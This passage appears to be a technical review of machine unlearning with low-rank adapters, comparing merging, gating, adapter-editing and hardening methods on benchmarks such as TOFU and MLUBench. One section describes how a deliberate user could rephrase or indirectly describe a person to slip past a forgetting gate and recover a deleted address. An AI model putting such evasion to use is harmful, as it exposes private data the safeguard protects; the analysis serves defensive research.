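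To see whether the overlap affected behavior, Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out each of 20 adapters in turn, merged the other 19 and asked the model about the people covered by the missing one. If the adapters worked independently, the model should have recovered those answers. Its accuracy was on average only 5.6 points higher than with the missing adapter running alone. A full recovery would probably have been much larger, since the original model answered about 88% of such questions correctly. In one of the 20 cases, the other adapters suppressed the answers at least as well as the missing one did.

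Their method, MCU, therefore tries to remove only harmful overlap. It works in three steps:

- It keeps the six strongest directions of each adapter, which hold about 90% of the update's squared size.
- It scales down the few rows that are much larger than the rest.
- It adjusts the directions so that no two adapters' reading or writing directions point against each other, while changing them as little as possible.

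The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B on questions about document images after 50 requests. The original model scored 89.0% on the forget set and 88.6% on the retain set.

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct addition | 47.9 | 80.7 |
| First two steps only | 36.0 | 84.2 |
| First two steps, then strict orthogonalization | 32.8 | 83.1 |
| Full MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 |

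Strict orthogonalization was slightly worse than MCU on both measures, as expected if it destroys some helpful overlap, but the differences were only 1.4 and 2.3 points. Most of the improvement over direct addition came from MCU's first two steps, which do not separate directions and account for 11.9 of the 16.5 points by which MCU lowered forget accuracy. Adjusting the directions without those steps lowered forget accuracy by only 4.4 points and reduced retain accuracy to 78.6%. A provider with several forgetting adapters should probably trim and balance them first.

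MCU also outperformed five general merging methods on the same adapters:

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, forget (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B, retain (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, forget (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, retain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (a scaled sum) | 42.8 | 76.5 | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| TIES | 39.5 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 36.9 |
| DARE | 36.7 | 80.1 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| TSV (reduces overlap between main directions) | 34.9 | 81.7 | 40.8 | 38.2 |
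| Core Space (merges in a shared low-rank basis) | 34.1 | 72.5 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 | 25.3 | 67.4 |

On LLaVA, the original model scored 68.0% on the retain set. MCU kept almost all of that score, while the other methods kept little more than half. The gap seems too large to be explained only by how MCU handles directions, since that step had a modest effect on Qwen. The merging coefficient may also contribute, since MCU set it to 1.0 on LLaVA and 0.4 on Qwen.

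These experiments, like those on CIFAR-100, combine only forgetting adapters. Two forgetting adapters that change the weights in the same direction may both be pushing the model away from revealing personal details, so keeping their overlap makes sense. A task adapter doesn't share that purpose, so strict separation might suit a forgetting adapter and a task adapter better than it suited these adapters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues caution that the geometry of the weights doesn't fully determine how two updates affect a model's outputs.

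### Whether perpendicular updates combine cleanly

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced exact separation and got no benefit from it. With two adapters, their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, uses a random mask to assign each output coordinate in a layer to one adapter, then doubles the remaining values to preserve their expected size. The adapters' masked outputs never share a nonzero coordinate, so their inner product is exactly zero.

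The researchers trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each for one object or animal, and combined every pair. They compared direct addition, the orthogonal masks and a control in which each adapter had an independent mask. The control dropped as many values as the orthogonal masks but allowed the adapters to overlap, so it separated the effect of orthogonality from that of dropping values.

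Five participants judged which images better represented both concepts, with a majority vote deciding each case. They preferred direct addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases. They were almost evenly split between the orthogonal version and the control, at 52.7% to 47.3%. Images from the different methods were very similar in content, with CLIP similarities above 0.91. Direct addition scored highest on all five measures of image quality, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that some interactions between adapters improve the images.

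Because of the control, this result is strong evidence against the assumption that perpendicular outputs keep two meanings separate. It is less relevant to methods such as OSRM, because the masks separate only the adapters' outputs, and both adapters still respond to every input.

The technique would also be a poor choice for forgetting. Suppose a layer outputs (1, 1, 1, 1) for some content and the forgetting adapter cancels it with (−1, −1, −1, −1). If the mask assigns the adapter only the first and third coordinates and doubles its values there, the output becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is as large as before. The cancellation works on average over many masks but fails for any single one. An adapter that adds a concept can tolerate this noise better than one that must cancel a signal precisely.

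A test on language models did separate the reading directions, with a similar outcome. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, with a new rank-16 adapter for each and all earlier adapters still running. In one version they added a penalty from O-LoRA that discourages a new adapter from reading the same directions as earlier ones. The penalty reduced the average reading overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, a difference too small to establish a benefit from only three runs.

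The two adapters had little overlap to remove. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces in a layer with 2,560 inputs, the width of Qwen3-4B, would overlap by about 0.006 on the measure defined above. The experiment therefore can't rule out that separation helps adapters that overlap heavily, but it suggests that adapters can interfere with each other even when their reading directions barely overlap.

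Two other studies point the same way but provide weaker evidence:

- Pulici and colleagues found that merging 16 or more of their nearly perpendicular adapters preserved only 12 to 16% of the gain in factual recall. But the merges averaged the updates, so each adapter ran at a sixteenth of its strength or less, and dilution could explain much of the loss.
- Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, found that the angle between adapters was a weak predictor of how well they combined. The combined Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, which left almost no room for a better method to show an advantage.

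The training data mattered far more than the directions in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. After they taught a model twenty facts, its accuracy on the earlier ones was 1% if they had repeated a single statement for each fact and 46% if they had used 24 varied examples. A separate test showed that the improvement came from the data for the *later* facts, which raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points on average. These adapters taught facts instead of suppressing them, so the result may not apply to forgetting. If it does, a customer's choice of training examples could affect the provider's deletion more than any constraint on the adapter's directions.

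## The view that adapters should be switched on input by input

A customer's database-query adapter may handle thousands of requests before one touches the provider's deletion, yet an always-on forgetting adapter alters the output for all of them. On this view, the provider should put a gate in front of the forgetting adapter so that it acts only on requests about the forgotten matter. The gate computes a value g between 0 and 1 from the prompt, and each layer returns

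W₀x + g · s_F B_F A_F x + s_T B_T A_T x

When the gate g is 0, the customer gets exactly the model they trained, however much the two adapters' directions overlap. To protect the task this way, the provider doesn't need the customer's cooperation or a retain set that resembles the customer's task. When g is 1, the layer computes the same sum as it would without a gate, so the task adapter can still restore the forgotten signal.

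The gate also needs a server that can change adapters between requests. If the server accepts only one adapter per request, the gate can switch between the customer's adapter and a copy of that adapter combined with the forgetting adapter.

### Matching the prompt to a concept

The simplest gate belongs to the SPM, the rank-one adapter that erases a concept from image generators. Lyu and colleagues multiply each SPM by

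γ = max(s_text, s_token)

where s_text is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the concept and the prompt, and s_token is the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt. Their example is a prompt for a swirling night sky in the style of Van Gogh. The text similarity is only 0.46, because the name is a small part of a long description. The token match is 1, so the SPM runs at full strength.

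The formula has no cutoff, so it weakens the adapter on unrelated prompts but may not switch it off completely. It can also activate the adapter for the wrong person. If each word is one token, a prompt for a portrait of Van Morrison contains half the tokens in "Van Gogh", so the SPM runs at half strength or more.

The gate protected other concepts when it was added to the Mickey Mouse SPM trained without anchoring. It more than halved the FID for images of Snoopy (to 42.3) and of legislators (to 28.3). But it also cut the erasure score almost in half, to 41.1%. This drop doesn't follow from the formula, since the test prompts contain the concept's name and γ should therefore be 1. Lyu and colleagues think CLIP is matching other parts of the picture, but a fully open gate shouldn't change those parts either.

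### A detector trained on the forget set

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, built a gate for language models. Their method, O3, uses a single rank-8 forgetting adapter, which it updates for each deletion request, and a separate detector for each request. The detector is a small text encoder, RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set. It works in four steps:

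- At every layer of the encoder, it measures how far the input lies from the average forgotten example, allowing for how widely those examples spread.
- It combines this distance with the input's cosine similarity to the closest single forgotten example.
- It collects the layers' scores into a vector and measures how far that vector lies from the boundary of a sphere fitted around the forget set's vectors.
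- It converts this distance into a weight for the forgetting adapter.

The last step compares the input's distance with the distances of the forgotten examples. Write p for the fraction of their fitted distribution that lies below the input's distance, and p′ for the same fraction at the mirror-image point on the other side of the median. The weight is

w = σ(10 · [1 − |p − p′|])

A typical forgotten question has p and p′ near 0.5, so w is almost 1. For an unrelated question, p is near 1 and p′ is near 0, so w is about σ(0), or 0.5. As printed, the formula never lowers the adapter below half strength, although the paper describes low weights as detaching it.

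The table gives accuracy on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, after three deletion requests. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the whole benchmark and used no separate task adapter. SOPO, a competing method, trains all the weights and uses a retain set, while O3 uses no retain set.

| | Forget set (%) | Held-out forgotten questions (%) | Other invented authors (%) | Real authors (%) | World facts (%) |
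|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| SOPO | 34.5 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| O3 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 86.1 |

Gradient ascent, which wrecked the model, scored 14 to 19% on the first three measures, so O3's forgetting is nearly as complete as this test can measure. The forgetting also persisted through some further training. After making the model unlearn four areas of school science, the researchers fine-tuned it on related questions from another dataset. Accuracy on held-out forgotten questions rose from 14.0% to 17.7% with O3, and from 27.9% to 58.2% with SOPO.

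It is less clear that the gate is what keeps accuracy high on retained requests. On CLINC150, a test of classifying users' requests, Gao and colleagues removed the part of the adapter's training loss that keeps its directions separate from those of earlier deletions. Accuracy on retained requests fell from 97.0% to 21.8%, with the gate running in both cases. If the gate had switched the adapter off for those requests, a change in the adapter's training could hardly have lowered accuracy by 75 points. A gate weight that never drops below 0.5 would explain the result.

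A true on/off switch performed worse at forgetting than soft weights. It applied the adapter at full strength when an input's distance fell within the range of the forget set's distances, and not at all otherwise. Accuracy on held-out forgotten science questions was 42.2% with the switch, against 14.0% with soft weights. Missed detections can't fully explain this, because accuracy was also higher on the forget set itself (38.0% against 9.3%), where every question lies within the range by definition. The switch in the experiment probably differed from the one the paper describes.

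### Sending each request to an adapter or to the untouched base

*MLUBench* describes a stricter design, LUMoE, for models that answer questions about images. LUMoE trains one forgetting adapter for each batch of deletions, with refusals as the target answers. For every request, the commercial model GLM-4V-Plus sorts the input into one of nine classes, such as films or buildings, then picks an entity from that class's list. If the entity is on a forget list, LUMoE merges the matching adapter into a copy of the model. Otherwise, the original base model answers.

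The benchmark covers 127 real entities in four batches, A to D. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 2, with higher ratings for clean refusals on forgotten entities and correct answers on retained ones. The scores below are shares of the maximum. The base model was LLaVA-7B, again without a task adapter, and only the router changes between rows.

| Router | Forget score, A / B / C / D | Retain score, A / B / C / D |
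|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-Plus | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.88 / 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Gemini | 1.00 / 0.93 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.91 / 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.91 / 0.93 |

Methods that updated the model's weights for each new batch did far worse. For example, gradient ascent's forget score on batch A fell from 0.38 at first to 0.01 after all four batches.

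The paper also reports a version without the gate, whose retain score on batch A fell from 0.51 to 0.27 over the four batches. This comparison overstates the gate's contribution, because the ungated version also trained on the batches in sequence, at less than a tenth of the learning rate. The missing gate can't explain why this version's forget score was only 0.56 after the first batch, because removing a gate can't make an adapter forget less.

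The questions never name their subject. A user shows a picture and asks who directed the film, so the router has to recognize the film from the picture. That is good evidence that a capable model can detect a forgotten subject without seeing its name. Detection takes about two seconds per question, several times as long as Rajput's small model took to read a long prompt.

### Weights from the adapters' own activations

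Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, avoid a separate detector. Their method, LoGo, runs the input once with every available adapter attached. In the last block of the model, it measures the size of each adapter's correction to the query projection at the prompt's final token:

sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢ h‖

where ΔWᵢ is the adapter's scaled update and h is the input to that projection. LoGo keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and weights each one by its share of their total. An alternative score rewards corrections concentrated in a few coordinates.

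With 260 task adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, LoGo averaged 38.3% on eight reasoning tasks using size and 40.0% using concentration, compared with 27.3% for the base model alone. Choosing 20 adapters by the similarity between the input and their training data, then averaging them equally, scored 42.5%. The tests included no forgetting adapters.

Using LoGo unchanged would make the strength of forgetting depend on which other adapters are loaded. Suppose the forgetting adapter scores 4 and the customer's adapter scores 6, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If eighteen other adapters are loaded and score 5 each, the total becomes 100 and the forgetting adapter's weight drops to 0.04.

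If the provider dropped the shares and used the score only to switch the forgetting adapter on, the adapter would switch on for the task inputs it damages most. A high score means a large correction, and for a customer's input, the size of the correction is also the size of the disturbance it causes in that layer. This gate would therefore help only where the damage was already small.

### One person, named and described

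Suppose the provider has made a model forget the home address of Maria Keller, an invented person, and a customer's task adapter is always on. One user asks for Maria Keller's address, and another asks for the address of the dentist who won the Altdorf chess championship in 2019, who is the same woman. With an SPM-style gate, the prompt that names her has a token match of 1. The prompt that only describes her has a token match of 0, so its gate value is the text similarity, assumed here to be 0.3.

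The two-dimensional layer from earlier shows the result. We assume that both prompts produce the forgotten input e₁ and that the gate is fully closed for the customer's ordinary input. The table gives the output along e₁ for each of the task adapter's two possible writing directions.

| Input | Gate value | Output along e₁, b = (0, 0.5) | Output along e₁, b = (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Maria Keller | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
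| Describes her | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary task input | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The ordinary input produces exactly the same output as it would without the forgetting adapter, whereas an always-on adapter would reduce that output to 0 or 0.5. If the model gives the address whenever the signal exceeds 0.2, it gives the address in response to the description with either task adapter. With b = (0.5, 0), it does so even for the named prompt, as it did with the always-on adapter.

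### What a missed detection costs

A missed request gets the full answer, because the base weights still hold it. If the gate misses a share m of forgotten questions, forget accuracy is

(1 − m) · (accuracy with both adapters) + m · (accuracy with the task adapter alone)

*MLUBench* makes it possible to estimate m. It includes only questions that the base answered correctly, so a question the router misses should usually score 0. Replacing GLM-4V-Plus with GPT-4o as the router lowered the forget score on batch C from 0.99 to 0.81 with the same adapters, which suggests that GPT-4o missed nearly a fifth of the questions that GLM-4V-Plus caught. LUMoE also sends an input to the untouched base whenever the router is unsure. This protects retained knowledge, but it also exposes forgotten knowledge when the router is unsure about a question that it should have caught.

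An average miss rate also understates the risk from a deliberate user. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets past the gate can reuse it for every other question about the same person. Gao and colleagues altered characters in TOFU questions and found that detection barely changed, but describing a person indirectly is a much stronger disguise. The gates above set their weights from the prompt, before the model writes its answer, so a request to list everyone who won the chess championship, with their addresses, might pass as harmless and still produce Maria Keller's address.

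Task adapters add another difficulty, which none of these experiments measured. A provider normally tunes its gate on ordinary questions to the base model. A customer's inputs might instead be pages of database schema followed by a one-line request. The forgotten name would contribute little to an embedding of the whole text, so the gate might miss it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder is limited on long, complex inputs. A detector trained on short questions about forgotten people may also react to any short question about a person, and a customer's task may consist almost entirely of such questions.

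### Moving the threshold

Defenders of gating reply that a provider can measure these errors and choose which kind to accept. If misses are more dangerous, it can lower the threshold until the forgetting adapter runs in every doubtful case. A false alarm does no more harm than an always-on adapter would on the same input. The gate may also justify using a less precise adapter that refuses more thoroughly, since most requests won't activate it.

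This caution has a greater downside when the customer's requests resemble the forgotten ones. Gao and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the chance that a random forgotten question looks more like the forget set than a random retained one does. It was 99.5% or higher between forgotten and retained science questions, but 92.5% between forgotten and retained authors at the second TOFU request. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, missing only 1% of forgotten questions would mean running the forgetting adapter on about 9% of retained questions at an AUROC of 99.5%, and about 61% at 92.5%. The gate would therefore do little to protect a task that involved people similar to the forgotten authors.

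False alarms also become more common as deletions accumulate. O3 uses the highest weight from any of its detectors. If thirty detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary requests, independently, then 26% of ordinary requests will trigger at least one. The router on CIFAR-100 had the opposite problem and left most of the forgotten images recognizable.

An overall error rate doesn't show which inputs a router gets wrong. *MLUBench* also tested two small open routers, with average accuracies of 97.1% and 98%. Three of the four retain scores stayed the same as with GLM-4V-Plus, but the score on batch B fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one router and 0.73 with the other. That batch has *Dragon Ball* on its forget list and retains *Naruto* and *One Piece*, cartoons that a small model could easily confuse with it.

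A provider therefore has to measure errors separately for each customer's task. The customer can run the gate over its own past requests and report how often the gate opens, without sharing the requests. Past requests will contain few questions about the forgotten material, so the provider has to estimate misses by writing such questions in the customer's format, with and without the forgotten names.

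## The view that forgetting must be trained for each descendant

On the fourth view, the provider has to train forgetting separately for each descendant, because an adapter fitted to the base model can cancel only what the base model contains. If the customer's training data included the forgotten facts, the task adapter may contain a second copy of them.

In the two-dimensional layer from earlier, the base gives the forgotten input a signal of 1 along e₁, and the forgetting adapter cancels it. Suppose the customer's task adapter has learned to add another 0.8 along e₁ for the same input. With both adapters running, 1 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.8 remains, which is enough to restore the answer. A forgetting coefficient of 1.8 would cancel this too, but on the plain base it would overshoot to −0.8. If the task adapter added its signal along e₂ instead, no forgetting coefficient could cancel it, because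 the forgetting adapter writes only along e₁.

Training does not always create a second copy. It changes little for facts the model already answers confidently, because the loss on them is close to zero. The risk should be greatest for facts the base model knew poorly, and for customers who train with the forgetting adapter running.

Some deletion requests concern only the task adapter. *U-CAN* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendation systems in which developers train a low-rank adapter on users' logs. When a user asks for deletion, a forgetting adapter fitted to the base has nothing to remove, because only the task adapter was trained on the logs. Adapters leak such data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) describes attacks that infer whether a record was in an adapter's training set by comparing the adapted model with the public base model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) links low-rank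 training to less leakage, but notes that attackers can still extract data from models fine-tuned on small datasets.

### Editing the task adapter

U-CAN compares how strongly each neuron responds to the two sets of data. With average activations v_f on the forget set and v_r on the retain set, the risk score is

max(0, v_f − γ · v_r)

With γ at 1, a neuron with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.7, and one with 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1. The method then estimates how much each weight contributes on retained data and shrinks the risky, less useful weights in the adapter, in one pass and without further training.

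*MAAT* edits the adapter more heavily, in four steps:

- It raises the loss on the forgotten answers by gradient ascent. If a step would also disturb retained answers, it first removes the part of the forget gradient g_f that lies along the retain gradient g_r, leaving g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.
- It scores each rank dimension, meaning one column of B and the matching row of A, by the size of its gradient on forget-set questions. In the feed-forward layers, it sets the highest-scoring dimensions to zero.
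- It subtracts a multiple of the highest-scoring half of B's columns from B.
- It repairs the damage by training the adapter to match its original outputs and activations on the retain set, while keeping its predictions on forgotten answers uncertain.

To test this, the researchers first taught an adapter both the facts to forget and the facts to keep. Another language model then judged the answers to 500 questions about each set of facts. Below, "forgotten" is the share of forget-set questions the model no longer answered correctly, and "kept" is the share of retain-set questions it still answered correctly.

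| Method | Llama 3.2-3B, forgotten / kept (%) | Gemma 3-4B, forgotten / kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.4 / 53.2 | 61.2 / 51.0 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 77.4 / 35.2 | 51.4 / 70.4 |
| Negating the whole adapter | 99.8 / 0.4 | 82.0 / 25.0 |
| MAAT | 77.4 / 71.6 | 64.0 / 61.8 |

Negating the whole adapter on Llama removed nearly everything, so the adapter held both kinds of fact. If this baseline uses the same subtraction as MAAT's third step, its coefficient of 1.0 cancels the adapter completely, which has the same effect as unloading the adapter file.

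MAAT has the best balance on Llama, but the model still answered more than a fifth of the questions it was meant to forget, which would not satisfy a privacy request. The comparison with retain-only training is also less impressive than it looks, because the Llama model trained only on the retained facts could answer oddly few of them, just 35%. On TOFU, retain-only training scored 67.0 / 45.1 and MAAT scored 67.5 / 46.6.

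In a smaller test, adding the third step raised forgetting from 43% to 71% and lowered retention from 90% to 76%. Pruning the attention layers instead produced about as much forgetting (70%) but left retention at only 54%.

None of this changes what the base model stores. If the base model and the task adapter both store a fact, the provider needs a forgetting adapter for the base model's copy and an edit for the task adapter's copy. *MAAT* did not test that combination.

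### Splitting the update in two

*Unmerge* removes part of a fine-tuned model's update without any gradient training on the data. It runs the forget and retain examples through the model once and finds the main input directions of each set in every layer. Write U for the layer's update, D for the part to subtract, and P_F and P_R for the projections onto the forget and retain directions. The method chooses D to minimize

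‖(U − D)P_F‖² + λ‖D P_R‖² + γ‖D‖²

The first term is small when little of the update still responds to forgotten inputs. The second protects retained inputs, and the third keeps the correction small. The exact solution multiplies the update's response along each forget direction by

g = 1 / (1 + γ + λσ²)

and subtracts the result, where σ is the cosine of the principal angle between that direction and the retain directions. With γ = 0 and λ = 4, the method subtracts all of the response in a direction that retained inputs don't use, half of it at a cosine of 0.5, and a fifth of it in a fully shared direction. A final coefficient, α, scales the whole correction.

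This would suit task adapters well. The exact solution is D = UM, where M depends only on the two sets of directions. For an adapter, U is B_T A_T, so subtracting αD gives B_T A_T(I − αM). The edit changes only the reading directions in A_T, and the file stays the same size. However, the researchers edited full weight updates, mostly in image classifiers.

On CIFAR-100, removing groups of five classes from a pretrained ResNet-50 took about 8 seconds. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to 0.1%, and test accuracy on the other classes was 79.3%, compared with 80.5% for a model retrained without the removed classes. SalUn, a method that trains on wrong labels, took 112 seconds and left 6.1% accuracy on the removed classes.

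The one language-model test was preliminary. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13 and a utility of 0.630, compared with a utility of 0.650 for a model trained only on the retained data. Forget quality is the p-value from a test for differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one, so values near 1 are best. McKinney and colleagues' K-FADE reached a forget quality of 0.87 when removing 5% of the authors from a different model, Llama-2-7B.

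Unmerge also needs the forgotten examples to share something that the retained ones lack. When the researchers used it to forget a random set of images, it changed almost nothing. When they used it to forget half the images of each class in a group, accuracy fell equally on both halves. Forgetting one person's record among thousands of similar ones in a customer's adapter may be closer to these cases than to forgetting a whole class.

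### Removing one contributor exactly

If the customer plans for deletions before training, the removal can be exact. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each contributor, such as one user, then merge the updates and keep only the merged update. To delete a contributor, they reproduce that contributor's update by repeating the training with the same random seed, software and hardware, then subtract it from the merged update. This leaves the model that the remaining contributors would have produced.

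Merging hundreds of updates usually ruins accuracy. To prevent this, SIFT-Masks draws a random sign for every weight before training and sets to zero any change with the opposite sign. It stores a mask for each contributor, with one bit per weight to record whether that weight changed. When that contributor uses the model, the mask selects the matching part of the merged update. Each mask depends only on the random signs and its contributor's data, so deleting one contributor leaves the other masks valid.

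The largest test used low-rank adapters for 2,500 Reddit users on FLAN-T5-Large, a model with 700 million parameters. Separate adapters scored 86% and took up 95 GB, while plain merging scored 59%. SIFT-Masks scored 82% with 3 GB. The savings in computing are even larger. If 500 contributors leave one after another, retraining on the remaining data after each departure takes as much computing as about 125,000 training runs on one contributor's data, while subtraction takes about 500.

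The method is awkward to use because the customer must have trained this way from the start and must keep each person's data until that person asks for its deletion. It also removes a user's contribution rather than a fact, so if two users mentioned Maria Keller's address, deleting one user's contribution leaves the other's copy. It cannot remove what the base model learned in pretraining.

### Hardening the forgetting in advance

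A provider could train the forgetting once, robustly enough to survive later fine-tuning, instead of repeating it for each descendant. This robustness is needed because even harmless fine-tuning can bring forgotten content back, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows.

ILU, the method in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, builds on the fact that fine-tuning stops moving a model once the gradient of its loss is zero. While unlearning, it pushes the model toward such a point for one harmless dataset, grade-school mathematics. As a stand-in for the full gradient, it places a dummy multiplier w, fixed at 1, on the model's output and adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

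L = L_unlearn + λ · (∂L_math/∂w)²

The researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology, then fine-tuned it on six ordinary tasks, five of which ILU had not used. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing scores 25%. The second column averages accuracy over all six tasks and three points during fine-tuning. RMU disrupts the model's activations on dangerous inputs.

| Method | Before fine-tuning (%) | During fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy on the new tasks (%) |
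|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64 | 63 | 82.5 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 82.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 82.3 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 80.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 81.2 |

ILU preserved most of RMU's forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new tasks. Using three datasets for the penalty instead of one did not improve results. On Llama-3-8B, ILU matched TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and took 118 minutes instead of 7,442. ILU was weaker when the later training included the forgotten material. After one pass over 60 forget-set examples, accuracy rose from 32% to 46% with ILU. With RMU alone, it rose to 64%, the level before unlearning.

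Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, simulate the later update during training. They start from a model θ₀ that has already undergone unlearning and add a forgetting adapter, EraseLoRA (E). In each round, a temporary adapter, TaskLoRA, relearns the forgotten answers on a copy of the model, and they record its update Δ. They then train E to keep those answers suppressed in the model θ₀ + E + Δ. The training loss therefore measures forgetting with both the forgetting adapter and a second update applied.

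The retain loss compares the updated model with EraseLoRA to θ₀ + Δ, the same model without EraseLoRA, so it penalizes only what EraseLoRA changes. Suppose the update Δ raises the probability of a useful answer from 0.6 to 0.8. If the loss used the model before the update as its reference, it would pull the probability back toward 0.6 and penalize ordinary learning.

The choice of reference mattered mainly for new tasks. The table shows results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain loss. Recovery is the overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

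| Training | Recovery after relearning 10% of the forget set | Recovery after ordinary fine-tuning | News classification after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning only | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0 |
| Rehearsal, reference before the update | 23.9 | 18.6 | 78.9 |
| Rehearsal, reference after the update | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2 |

Across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, full rehearsal lowered recovery by 28.8 points on average after relearning and by 9.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points, partly because a final step picks the saved version that learns best in short trials.

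Rehearsal didn't make every method robust. With RMU on the same model, recovery after relearning was still 52.3, down from 88.0. With NPO and no rehearsal, recovery was only 18.2, lower than for the rehearsed model in the table. But on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people, NPO left the same Llama model with 56% accuracy on retained questions, compared with 88% for gradient ascent with rehearsal. The choice of forget loss may therefore matter as much as the hardening, and a robust loss can also damage knowledge the model is meant to keep.

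Both studies fine-tune a model that has already forgotten, and neither adds a task adapter that was trained earlier, on the original base. Li, Tao and colleagues' loss might cover this case if Δ were replaced with the customer's actual adapter. The reference would then be the model the customer already uses, so the retain loss would protect the customer's task directly, provided the retain set included similar inputs. This would be training for one descendant, as in the fourth view. Li, Tao and colleagues did not try it, and their method already needs a separate rehearsal for every unlearned model.

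### The cost, and what the other views answer

With 20 customers and 30 separate deletions, training forgetting for each descendant takes 600 runs instead of 30, plus more whenever a customer retrains an adapter. A run may take only minutes, so the larger problem is probably that the provider needs every customer's adapter and may not host them all.

Getting the data is harder still. U-CAN, MAAT and Unmerge all need examples to keep as well as examples to forget. For a task adapter, the examples to keep are the customer's own records, which the provider may have no right to see. If the customer does the training instead, the provider has to hand over the forget set, which creates the same privacy problem as OSRM. A provider can reduce the work by first testing each descendant on the forget-set questions and retraining only those that give the forgotten answers, but it still needs access to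 every descendant.

A single forgetting adapter could be trained on simulated descendants, as in TRACE, which would spread the cost of training over all customers. The simulations would have to include task data that contains the forgotten facts. This is a better defense of a single adapter than adding the stored update of McKinney and colleagues again, which helps only a provider that controls the final model.

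The argument for separate directions is weaker here, because a customer who trains on the forgotten facts can store them in directions the forgetting adapter doesn't use. Unmerge's results also suggest that separation is hardest when forgotten and retained records look alike.

Gating is the most direct answer to this view. When the gate detects a forgotten subject, the server can switch off the task adapter and run the base model with only the forgetting adapter, so the copy of the fact in the customer's adapter isn't used either. The provider needs neither the customer's data nor a new training run. However, the customer loses the trained skill on flagged requests, and when the gate misses a request, the response can use both the base model's copy of the fact and the task adapter's.

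## When a task adapter brings forgotten behavior back

All four views depend on how easily a task adapter undoes forgetting. The most direct test is to train a forgetting adapter and a task adapter separately on the same base model, run them together, and ask for the forgotten content. Researchers have run this test with image generators and with refusals in language models. Nobody appears to have published one for an adapter that makes a language model forget facts, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

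### An erasing adapter and a style adapter

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They trained low-rank adapters to erase nudity, using the losses of ESD and SDD, two methods that normally fine-tune the model itself. Their task adapters taught the model to draw in the style of three sets of cartoon images: Pokémon, Naruto, and pictures from the website Danbooru. None of the images showed nudity, but the Danbooru set was deliberately borderline.

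They trained each style adapter in two ways. In the parallel version, they detached the erasing adapter, trained the style adapter on the original base, and then combined the two. In the sequential version, they left the erasing adapter attached during training. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of explicit or suggestive prompts.

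| Run | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Base after style training | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD adapter alone | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| ESD and style, parallel | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| ESD and style, sequential | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD adapter alone | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| SDD and style, parallel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| SDD and style, sequential | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

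The parallel version kept nearly all of the erasure. The clearest exception is ESD with the Danbooru style adapter. On the most explicit prompts, adding the adapter in parallel raised the share of flagged images from 8% to 19%, and training it in sequence raised it to 50%. Kim and colleagues warn that their detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for body parts, so differences of a few points mean little.

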